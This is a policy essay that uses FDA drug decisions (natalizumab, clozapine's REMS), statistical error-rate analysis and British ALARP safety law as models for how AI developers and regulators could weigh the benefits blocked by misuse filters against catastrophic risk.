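Six in 2,958 is about two per 1,000, close to natalizumab's PML rate in 2012. The two decisions may still be consistent, because the drugs' benefits differ and, as Giovannoni recognises, the FDA's main practical worry is whether patients outside a trial would keep up the tests. But the framework doesn't specify how much benefit would have justified the risk, so an outsider can't tell whether the FDA accepted the same risk for a given benefit with both drugs.

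### Asking patients how much risk they would take

One way to find that rate is to ask the people who will bear the risk. A patient's *maximum acceptable risk* is the highest chance of a given harm they would tolerate for a given benefit.

*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* shows how researchers measure the risk people will accept from a treatment. Participants imagined that they had painful joints and a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years. They chose between doing nothing and taking a year-long treatment that cut the chance to 20% but might have side effects. Depending on the answer, the researchers then raised or lowered one side-effect risk until the participant's choice changed, keeping the other risks fixed.

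Other surveys ask people to choose repeatedly between invented treatments, then work out the trade-offs statistically. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* did this with patients who had multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For two more years without a relapse, patients who were willing to trade would accept up to an 8% chance of dying from the treatment if it carried no risk of a hospital stay for severe side effects, or up to a 30% chance of such a stay if it carried no risk of death. If 8% is the break-even point, these patients considered a treatment death about 12 times as bad as the two extra years were good.

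The researchers calculated that 8% only for patients who made trade-offs. They excluded those who consistently chose whatever minimised the risk of death and those whose answers revealed no clear preference.

The two limits also can't be added together. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that surveys usually measure tolerance for each risk with the others held fixed, although a patient has to accept all the risks together. Someone who would accept either an 8% risk of death or a 30% risk of hospitalization might well refuse a treatment with both.

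Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013), in *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, surveyed 114 people who were taking natalizumab in July 2011. They gave each person a risk-acceptance score and recorded how severe the patients thought their disease was, their personality traits, and their risk factors for PML. Such a score can help explain why some patients tolerate more danger than others, but it can't supply a break-even rate because it isn't measured in the same units as the drug's benefit. Everyone surveyed had already agreed to take the drug, and patients who had refused it because of PML would probably have scored lower.

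Patients may also misjudge the risk they have accepted. *A systematic review to explore patients' MS knowledge and MS risk knowledge* cites a study in which 51.5% of patients underestimated the danger of PML after two years on natalizumab. Surveys that state the risk in the question partly avoid this problem, though people can struggle to grasp the difference between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

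### Setting the error rate from the costs of error

A regulator can also decide how strict to be by weighing the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work against the harm of rejecting one that does. Drug trials usually limit the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the limit that would minimise the total harm to patients.

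Leaving out the harm that occurs during the trial itself, the expected harm is

*N* × (½ *c*₁*α* + ½ *c*₂*β*)

where *N* is the number of patients with the disease, *α* is the chance of approving the drug if it is ineffective, and *β* is the chance of rejecting it if it is effective. The halves mean that the drug is as likely to work as not. The cost *c*₁ is the harm that an ineffective drug's side effects do to each patient, and *c*₂ is the harm to each patient who goes without an effective one.

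Montazerhodjat and Lo took *c*₁ and *c*₂ from US health statistics, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). For every drug, they set *c*₁ to 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment. They set *c*₂ to the severity of the disease, which combines deaths with years of disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.

A trial produces a test score that averages 0 for an ineffective drug and some higher number, *m*, for an effective one. The regulator approves the drug if the score is above a cut-off. Making *α* smaller means raising the cut-off, which makes *β* larger. The expected harm is lowest when the cut-off is

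*m*/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/*m*

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. With 1,027 patients in each half of the trial, *m* is about 2.8, so the halfway point is 1.4. The correction lowers the cut-off by 0.8 to about 0.6, which lets through roughly 28% of ineffective drugs.

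| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the disease | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Best size of trial (patients per half) | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Tolerated chance of approving an ineffective drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Chance of approving an effective drug | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The best trial for pancreatic cancer is smaller because the full calculation also counts the harm of making dying patients wait for the result. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best significance threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the standard 2.5% is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

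The tolerated rate is the share of useless drugs that get approved, which differs from the share of approved drugs that are useless. If half the drugs tested for pancreatic cancer work, a tolerated rate of 27.9% means that about 22% of the approved drugs don't work.

The calculation can also start from a trial design and find the kind of disease it would suit best. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that a trial with the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug, and a 90% chance of approving an effective one, would be ideal for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people. All 25 leading causes of death they studied were more severe.

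The direction of these results is more convincing than the exact percentages. The analysis assumes that a good drug would relieve the entire burden of the disease, although few cancer drugs are cures. If a good drug relieved only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, *c*₂ would be 0.07. The tolerated rate would then be close to the 4.5% that Montazerhodjat and Lo calculated for a type of viral pneumonia, another fairly rare disease with that severity. The analysis also uses one value of *c*₁ for every drug, which is questionable because some cancer drugs are very toxic.

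The result is just as sensitive to the share of drugs that work. When Montazerhodjat and Lo assumed a 60% rather than a 50% chance that a pancreatic cancer drug was effective, the tolerated rate rose from 27.9% to 51.2%. That share may depend on how strict the regulator is. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models companies that know more about their own drugs than the regulator does and decide whether to pay perhaps $50 million for a final trial. A looser standard would make weaker candidates worth testing, so more of the drugs submitted would be useless.

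### When strangers bear the risk

A patient who takes natalizumab bears most of the danger and gets most of the benefit, but if someone uses an AI model to make a virus more dangerous, the people harmed are mostly strangers who never agreed to the risk. A maximum acceptable risk survey of AI users would therefore measure how much danger they were willing to impose on others. Researchers could instead survey the general public, who would share both the danger and the benefit of any new medicines. But they would have to ask about tiny, disputed probabilities of an epidemic, and half the patients in the MS study got the risk of their own drug wrong.

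The same kind of survey would work better for measuring what users lose when a model is blocked. A virologist could choose between a weaker model now and the full model after an identity check and a two-week wait. Like a patient, the virologist would bear the drawbacks of either option, so the answers would give a reasonable estimate of *B*.

Medicine has some experience with harm to third parties. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, it counts misuse, addiction and overdose among people who were never prescribed the drug, and Congress has confirmed that it may do so. The FDA's benefit-risk framework can therefore cover AI misuse with little change. In the framework's table, the row for current treatments would list rival models and the fallback model. For Anthropic's August 2026 biology change, the risk row would be almost empty, which is a reason to require developers to publish such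 a table.

The framework still applies when the probability of harm is poorly known, but the Isakov calculation can't produce a useful percentage in that case. PML cases occurred one at a time and doctors could count them, yet published estimates of the average risk ranged from 1.2 per 10,000 to 4.08 per 1,000. The harm AI developers fear most might happen only once, and its likelihood depends on people who will adapt to the safeguards they meet.

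Suppose that *H* is uncertain by a factor of about 250, like the deaths in Righetti's bioterrorism scenario, and that a filter separates dangerous from harmless requests as well as model B did. Under the cut-off formula, the best cut-off then moves by ln(250)/3, or about 1.8 standard deviations, between the lowest and highest estimates of *H*. If the best filter for the lowest estimate blocks 1% of harmless requests, the best one for the highest blocks about 31%, so a developer could defend almost any filter with such a calculation.

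The reasoning behind the calculation still holds. It is probably wrong for a filter to be equally strict about every subject, just as it is to use 2.5% for every disease. A filter should be much stricter about making viruses spread more easily than about school biology. The formula can also be run backwards, as the break-even rule can.

Better sorting of users by risk has the most to offer AI, but the most obvious obstacle is that attackers have every reason to cheat. The antibody test works because patients can't easily fake the result and have no reason to want to. All 54 PML patients whose blood had been stored before diagnosis tested positive. No known test of an AI user's intentions is nearly as reliable. Checks on identity and workplace are harder to fake than the wording of a request, but the scientists in Anthropic's September cases would have passed some of them, because they were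 in fact scientists. Vetted access can still improve the exchange rate, though nobody has shown that it separates users whose risks differ by anything close to a factor of 120, as the antibody test and other risk factors did for patients. Developers would also need to repeat the checks, as doctors repeat the blood test.

The easiest method to borrow would be a trial that measures the benefit. The natalizumab trial measured what patients would lose without the drug before anyone had to weigh that loss against PML. An AI developer could do the same by giving the full model to half of a group of vetted biologists and the fallback model to the other half, then comparing their work after a few months. This would replace a guess about *B* with a measurement, without requiring anyone to estimate the chance of an attack.

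## Clozapine: a safety rule that was dropped

The FDA let natalizumab return with registration and check-ups for every patient. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, had similar controls in the United States from 1989 until 2025, when the FDA dropped them. The agency still recommends the same blood tests, but patients no longer have to prove to a central registry that they have had them.

### The benefit and the hazard

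Antipsychotic drugs control hallucinations and delusions in most people with schizophrenia, but about a fifth to a third get too little relief from the usual ones. Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for these patients. The agency's briefing document for its advisers, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), describes the main trial, in patients who had already tried at least three drugs without success. After six weeks, 30% of those randomly assigned to clozapine had responded, compared with 4% of those assigned to an older antipsychotic.

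A second randomised trial compared clozapine with olanzapine, a newer antipsychotic, in 956 patients at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24% of the clozapine group attempted suicide or were hospitalised because of an imminent risk of it, compared with 32% of the olanzapine group. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Elimination of the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Clozapine* (2025) notes that this trial was open-label, so everyone knew which drug each patient was taking. That could have influenced decisions about whether to admit patients to hospital.

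The hazard is severe neutropenia, a very low number of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight infection. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1975, soon after clozapine went on sale in Finland, 17 patients developed the condition and eight died. Several countries withdrew the drug.

When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it estimated that 1.3% of patients would develop severe neutropenia in the first year. In more recent studies of patients who had regular blood tests, the figure was between 0.4% and 1%. Of the 112 cases known worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. By 1997, with weekly testing in place, about 3% of 585 cases were fatal. Testing probably explains much of that fall, because doctors can stop the drug before an infection takes hold. But weekly tests also detect cases that would otherwise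 have gone unnoticed, which lowers the percentage of cases that are fatal without preventing any deaths.

In a Finnish study of 61,769 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 14,037 took clozapine, and four of them (2.8 per 10,000) died within 30 days of a diagnosis of severe neutropenia. The rate on other antipsychotics was 0.6 per 10,000. At the Finnish death rate and the first trial's response rates, clozapine produces roughly 900 extra responses for each death from neutropenia. This ratio leaves out clozapine's other dangers, which include seizures, heart inflammation and bowel obstruction.

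The risk is concentrated in the first few months. In 1997 the manufacturer, Novartis, gave the FDA figures for 96,821 US patients, who then needed a blood test every week for as long as they took the drug. The last column shows the number of weekly tests per case.

| Time on clozapine | Cases per 1,000 patients per year | Weekly tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Third month | 29.1 | about 1,800 |
| First six months | 8.6 | about 6,000 |
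| Six months to two years | 0.7 | about 74,000 |
| Two to 3.5 years | 0.4 | 130,000 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 years | 0.2 | 260,000 |

The tests also catch smaller falls in time to prevent severe cases, so they are worth more than the table shows. Even so, a test in the third month was far more likely to find a severe case than one after four years. In 1997 the FDA's outside advisers recommended making testing optional after the first year. The agency did not agree, but in 1998 it reduced testing to every two weeks after the first six months of treatment, and in 2005 to every four weeks after the first year.

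The Novartis figures make the late risk look more certain than it is. A study of 6,488 patients in the Veterans Affairs health system found 1.9 cases per 1,000 patients per year between the fifth and eighth years of treatment. That is nearly ten times the lowest rate in the table, though it is based on only five cases.

### What had to happen before each supply

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS, is a set of conditions that the FDA imposes on a drug when it thinks that a warning on the label is not enough. Clozapine's REMS replaced six separate manufacturers' registries in 2015. As the FDA approved it, the programme worked like this:

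1. The doctor read the safety guidance, passed a test on it and registered. The pharmacy did the same.
2. The doctor explained the risk to the patient, ordered a first blood test and enrolled the patient in the registry.
3. The patient had a blood test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and every four weeks after that.
4. The doctor reported the results to the registry.
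5. Before each supply, the pharmacy asked the registry for permission. The registry checked the doctor's registration, the patient's enrolment, and whether the latest neutrophil count was recent and high enough. If the count was too low, the doctor could sign to continue treatment.

This came to about 39 blood tests in the first year and 13 in each later year. A patient could have every test on time and still go without the drug because somebody had not filed the result. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would be refused clozapine if the registry required a current result, and the FDA never enforced that requirement.

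In November 2021 the programme moved to a new computer system, and every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to register again. Callers waited a long time for help, and many patients had their treatment interrupted. This was dangerous because psychosis can return quickly when a patient suddenly stops taking clozapine. The FDA told pharmacies they could supply the drug without the registry's permission, and it never restored the requirement. The manufacturers' later reports suggested that more than 45,000 patients a year could have their treatment delayed or withheld under full enforcement.

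### Who went without

About 148,000 people in the United States received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023. The FDA estimates that between 814,000 and 1.2 million Americans have schizophrenia that resists other drugs, so at most 18% of them were taking it. The gap is large, though clozapine would not suit everyone in that group.

The REMS was only one cause. Many doctors have little experience with clozapine and worry about its other side effects, and some patients refuse regular blood tests. *Clozapine prescribing in Germany* reports that outpatient use also fell by 16% there between 2012 and 2022, although Germany was never part of the US programme. Still, in a survey of 196 US doctors who had prescribed clozapine, almost 60% said that the safety requirements had delayed treatment, but 77% said that the blood tests were clinically necessary.

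The rules also produced false positives, mainly among Black patients. Many people of African descent naturally have low neutrophil counts, without apparent harm to their health. The programme used one cut-off for everybody, which prevented many African Americans from starting clozapine or staying on it. In 2015, the FDA introduced a separate cut-off for people with this trait.

Clozapine may also prevent deaths, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it relieves symptoms. The manufacturers' *Briefing Document Clozapine REMS* (CPMG, 2024) states that patients on clozapine appear to live longer than those on other antipsychotics, and links the drug to fewer suicides. The studies comparing lifespans are observational. Patients who stay on clozapine for years are those who tolerate it and keep their appointments, and they see medical staff often, so they might have lived longer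 on another drug too. But their schizophrenia also tends to be more severe, which could hide part of the benefit. The suicide trial was randomised, which avoids these problems, but its main result combined deaths with attempts and hospital stays, so it does not show that clozapine saves lives.

### The decision to end the programme

The FDA began to re-evaluate the programme in September 2023. It found that the risk of neutropenia had not changed since 1989 and that frequent testing was still necessary. But doctors knew much more about the risk than in 1989, when psychiatrists did not routinely monitor blood counts. The agency could not determine whether the REMS made doctors test more often, partly because the programme had never fully operated.

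In November 2024 the FDA asked its advisers whether safe use required doctors and pharmacies to document test results through the REMS, and whether it required the programme's training. They voted 14 to 1 against each requirement. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist who voted with the majority, hoped for ways to support monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach". The FDA did not ask the panel to vote on ending the whole programme, according to The Hospitalist.

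In February 2025 the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the REMS, and on 13 June it formally removed the program. FDA (2025) said that the drug's label, with its prominent warning and a new guide for patients, was enough to manage the risk, and that it expected access to improve. The testing schedule is still recommended, but pharmacies can now supply clozapine without knowing the patient's neutrophil count.

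Even the recommended schedule may be stricter than necessary. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, a review, cites a large study that found no added risk when patients went from monthly tests to one every three months after the first year. Preusch and colleagues note that the European regulator allows yearly tests after two years without neutropenia.

### The case for keeping the checks

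Diana Zuckerman, president of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, wanted a lighter programme that kept careful monitoring in the early months. In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Joint Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), she argued that some doctors never read a drug's label and others forget it. She added that many doctors had kept following the REMS while the FDA was not enforcing it. So their behaviour in those years doesn't show what they would do without a programme.

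Insurance records partly support her. Patients starting clozapine should have about four tests a month, but the medians in two studies were 2.1 and 3.1. Farchione (2024) reports in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* that about 20% of patients had no recorded test in the first six months. The records probably miss some tests, and the FDA's studies found very few deaths despite the gaps, but testing fell furthest short of the schedule when it mattered most.

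Walter Dunn, the only adviser who voted for both requirements, suggested a role for the REMS during the first 18 weeks, with an exception for patients who could not otherwise get the drug. This fits the pattern of risk much better than lifelong reporting did. But it might not have been much simpler to run. FDA officials told the panel that even a programme that only trained doctors would need registered pharmacies, because someone has to check the doctor's training before supplying the drug. After the failures of 2015 and 2021, the agency had good reason to doubt that a smaller registry would work smoothly.

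Whether removing the REMS was right depends on how many patients now go untested. Suppose that 1,000 patients start clozapine and that, without the REMS, one in ten has no blood tests. Suppose also that untested patients die at the rate implied by the 1980s figures, 35% of 1.3%, or about 4.5 per 1,000. Deaths from neutropenia would rise from about 0.3 to 0.7 per 1,000 patients. If simpler rules also brought another 100 patients into treatment, about 26 more people would respond, and there would be half an extra death overall. That is around 50 responses per death, far fewer than the 900 for the drug as a whole. The real ratio is probably better, because doctors now treat severe neutropenia more effectively, but the example shows why a drug's good average record isn't enough to decide whether to remove a safety rule.

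There is little evidence on what has happened since the rule was removed. Preusch and colleagues studied a large US database of medical records and found that new prescriptions rose from an average of 9.9 per 10,000 patients a month before March 2025 to 15.0 afterwards. The number of new prescriptions fell, however, from 154 to 140 a month. The rate rose because the number of patients in the database who could start clozapine fell by about a third, and those who remained may have differed from those who left. The study had no comparison group and did not measure neutropenia or deaths. It found no sudden jump in March 2025, which is unsurprising because pharmacies had been free to bypass the registry since 2021.

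### Recorded deaths and unrecorded ones

If a patient on clozapine dies of an infection with almost no neutrophils, the doctor can identify the drug as the cause and report it. When patients who were never offered clozapine die by suicide, their death certificates don't mention the drug, and researchers can detect these deaths only by comparing large groups of patients. Because a regulator can be blamed more easily for an identifiable death from the drug, it has a reason to keep a restriction even after the restriction does more harm than good.

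The registry had the same bias. It held records of people who received clozapine but not of those whose doctors avoided prescribing it. Its data on neutropenia, the harm it existed to prevent, were also unreliable. After the 2021 change, the number of patients with a reported count low enough for severe neutropenia rose to 5,467, from no more than 241 in any earlier reporting period. Many doctors had apparently entered a healthy count of 8,000 as 8. In the last two reporting periods, doctors reported harm from neutropenia in 709 patients, but the registry recorded the outcome for only seven.

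Zuckerman's side of the argument is also missing evidence, because the harm a restriction prevents is hard to see. If a doctor stops clozapine after a poor test result, the patient never learns whether the test saved their life. Successful testing also makes neutropenia look too rare to need testing.

Scheduled reviews help only if they collect the right evidence. The manufacturers had to assess the REMS every 12 months at first and later every 18 months. Much of what they measured was compliance, such as late forms, refused authorisations and doctors' test scores. The FDA had to commission separate studies to learn how dangerous the drug was and how often doctors tested. Outside pressure also mattered. Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) credits "a long and determined advocacy effort", and several patients' and families' groups spoke at the 2024 meeting.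 People who lose a little from a restriction, or don't know they have lost anything, are unlikely to organise like this.

### What a developer would have to record

An AI company that wanted to review a refusal rule the way the FDA reviewed the REMS would need similar evidence. The company would have to start collecting that evidence when it introduced the rule.

| Question | The FDA's evidence | A developer's equivalent |
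|---|---|---|
| How serious did the hazard look at first? | Cases and deaths known in 1989 | A dated estimate of *H* and of uplift, with reasons |
| How serious is it now? | Medical records from several health systems | Expert review of a random sample of blocked requests, and new comparisons with rival models |
| What does this rule add to other safeguards? | Unknown | The same attacks with the rule on and off |
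| Who goes without? | Prescriptions compared with the number of eligible patients | Blocks by subject and profession, and surveys of people who have stopped asking |
| What do they lose? | Randomised trials against other drugs | Results of the same work with the full model and the fallback |

The FDA could not determine what its rule added, but an AI developer can answer that question about a filter more easily. It can test one filter at a time in a closed setting, without putting anyone at risk. It can also run a proposed looser filter alongside the current one, without acting on its decisions, and have experts read a sample of the requests on which the two disagree. This comparison would have supplied the figure missing from Anthropic's August 2026 biology change, the number of dangerous requests that the narrower filter let through.

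Logs of blocked requests would miss a biologist who stopped using the model after a week of refusals, just as the clozapine registry missed patients whose doctors never prescribed the drug. To find these people, a developer would need to ask professionals who no longer use the model, or compare how much a profession used it before and after the rule. Detailed records of what people ask also reduce users' privacy, so the developer should keep only a sample, for a limited time.

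The review needs a date, and it should come much sooner than it did for clozapine, because new models can change both the hazard and the value of the fallback within months. A rule against a catastrophic hazard shouldn't lapse automatically if the developer misses the date, since a paperwork delay could then remove a safeguard that still works. But the developer should have to publish its evidence by that date and give a reason for keeping the rule.

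## How safety law sets the rate

The FDA dropped clozapine's registry without a formula for how many missed treatments are as bad as one death. British workplace safety law comes closer to having one. Employers must take a precaution even when it costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents, and the regulator has published rough figures for how much more. The main rules for AI contain nothing comparable and barely mention the useful capability that a safeguard can remove.

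### The British rule

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers, and other people affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if it can show "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

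The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, calls this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, explains that the employer should adopt a precaution unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate, so the test is weighted towards taking the precaution. In the guide's two easy examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

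Inspectors compare an employer's precautions with recognised good practice, so they rarely need to calculate anything. One firm's unusually strict precautions don't become the standard for its rivals until HSE recognises them as good practice. A new technology may have no good practice to follow, in which case the employer has to compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. A cost-benefit analysis may help, but HSE doesn't allow it to be the whole argument or to undermine existing good practice.

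The calculation itself is short. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated by the association of British pipeline operators, treats a precaution as not worth taking when

cost / benefit > *D*

where *D* is the disproportion factor. An ordinary cost-benefit test would set *D* at 1. HSE has no formula for *D* and decides each case separately, but some of its inspectors use rules of thumb from a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These put *D* at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) cites another passage from the Edwards judgment for the principle behind the rising factor, that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

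The legal basis is less secure than HSE's guidance may suggest. The safety magazine SHP points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and came before the 1974 Act, which employers can be prosecuted for breaking. But the House of Lords later cited *Edwards* in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), a case under the Act. Lord Jauncey held that the likelihood of a risk must be weighed against the cost and other means of eliminating it.

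In the break-even rule for AI requests, the disproportion factor multiplies the harm. A developer would have to block a request when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *DH*).

The value of *D* can change the choice between the narrow and broad filters in the earlier example. The broad filter stopped one more dangerous request and blocked about 90,000 more harmless ones. If answering a dangerous request is as bad as blocking 20,000 harmless ones, the extra blocks do 4.5 times as much harm as they prevent. A developer could reject the broad filter if *D* were 3, but would have to adopt it if *D* were 10, even though the narrow filter is better for society by 70,000 *B*.

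### A small chance of 10,000 deaths

HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output.

Suppose that misuse of an AI model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, and that a safeguard would remove the whole risk. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, and preventing them is worth £226,400 a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to accept a cost of up to about £2.3 million a year.

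| Yearly chance of 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths a year | Value of preventing them | Largest cost required if *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | £226,400 | £2.26 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | £2.26 million | £22.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | £22.6 million | £226 million |

If blocking a harmless request costs £1 on average, the first row would justify 2.26 million mistaken blocks a year and the last row 226 million. The choice of *D* matters much less, since using HSE's highest public factor instead of its lowest multiplies the result by only five.

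HSE recommends varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. That works reasonably well for a chemical plant, where engineers have records of how often valves and alarms fail. It helps much less with AI misuse, because nobody can confidently rule out either the first row or the last. The experts surveyed in July 2025 thought that several advances in AI would raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. Taken literally, the increase means 1,200 more expected deaths a year worldwide, and preventing them would be worth £2.7 billion before applying any disproportion factor. That figure covers all AI models together, so we can infer little from it about how much of the risk any one filter would remove.

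British law deals with uncertainty partly by putting the burden of proof on employers, who must take a precaution unless they can show that the risk is small enough to ignore. The same rule for AI would favour broad filters whenever a catastrophe was plausible, because no developer could prove that its model would never contribute to one. The Health and Safety Executive tells its staff that the law doesn't require every conceivable control or zero risk, but a developer would still struggle to show that it had done enough.

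The British test also leaves users' losses out of the sacrifice. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major industrial hazards, defines the sacrifice as what the employer needs to give up to carry out the precaution, less any savings the employer makes. A classifier costs its developer little. Anthropic's design from January 2026 probably added less than 1% to the cost of running a model. Most of the loss falls on harmless users, and it costs the developer money only if they complain or leave. A regulator that copied the test without adding users' losses would require filters far broader than the benefit could justify.

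Those losses may include deaths, for example if a filter meant to prevent misuse also delays a vaccine. It would then be hard to defend counting each death from misuse ten times and each death from the delay once. A disproportion factor makes more sense when the precaution sacrifices only money or convenience.

### What the AI rules require

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must decide which risks are "acceptable" before it puts a model on the market. For each major risk, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explains why staying within its limits is safe enough. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,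 the company compares its risk estimates with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

The code therefore requires a company to state a limit on risk, but lets the company choose it. The risk estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. The company must also include a safety margin, which here means an allowance for errors in its estimates and for safeguards that fail. This allowance is different from the harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose, though a larger allowance could easily increase their number.

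The code's proportionality principle mainly concerns how much scrutiny a risk deserves. Its wording, "proportionate to the risks", doesn't mention what users lose. The clearest reference to lost benefit is in an introductory passage about innovation, which encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". That aim is sensible, and "unduly" implies that some losses are too large, but the passage sets no limit and doesn't require anyone to measure the loss. The next introductory passage endorses precaution where the science is incomplete, which could support a broader block.

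A company must also give the EU's AI Office a report that includes the subjects its model should refuse to help with. The report would show, for example, that a model refuses virology questions, but not how many vaccine researchers it refuses to help by mistake.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" and what they do about them. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. It sets these thresholds for harm but doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe must be before a developer has to act. It also doesn't require developers to report the harmless requests they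 block.

SB 53 includes a version of uplift by excluding risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a large AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to claim this exclusion. This avoids the problem of using existing models as the baseline.

New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to setting a rate. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts often judge whether a risk was unreasonable with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. This is roughly the British test with *D* equal to 1, and a court could have considered lost usefulness as part of the burden. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the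 Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced the ban with duties much like California's. The new duties are due to take effect in January 2027.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has even less to do with the exchange rate. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

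In December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of these commitments covers harmless capability.

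| Rule | Operative words | Does it set an exchange rate? | Treatment of lost benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | "acceptable" | No, but companies must state their own limits on risk | An aim of not "unduly reducing" useful biomedical capability |
| SB 53 | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | No, but companies must explain their thresholds | None |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | It would have left one to the courts | Possible, as part of what is reasonable |
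| RAISE Act, amended | Similar to SB 53 | No, but companies must explain their approach | None |
| White House accord | "minimum internal standards" | No | None |

None of these rules requires developers to state the exchange rate they choose whenever they set a filter. The rules also add to the pressure to block too much, because they focus on catastrophic harm.

### A ceiling on risk

A regulator could forbid any model whose risk is above a fixed level, however useful the model is. British practice already has a similar limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous substances, divides risks into acceptable, tolerable and intolerable. Employers can normally weigh costs against benefits only when a risk is acceptable or tolerable.

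The best reason for a ceiling is that the people in danger may get little or nothing in return. Without one, a company could justify a large risk to strangers by citing even larger benefits to its customers. A ceiling can also be set before anyone knows how profitable a model will be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar case for the EU code, which requires companies to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable instead of using their discretion around the time of release.

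That advantage is weaker when companies can rewrite their own limits, because they could not change a regulator's limit as easily. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological weapons in August 2026, and a company that had signed the EU code could make the same kind of change if it recorded how and why.

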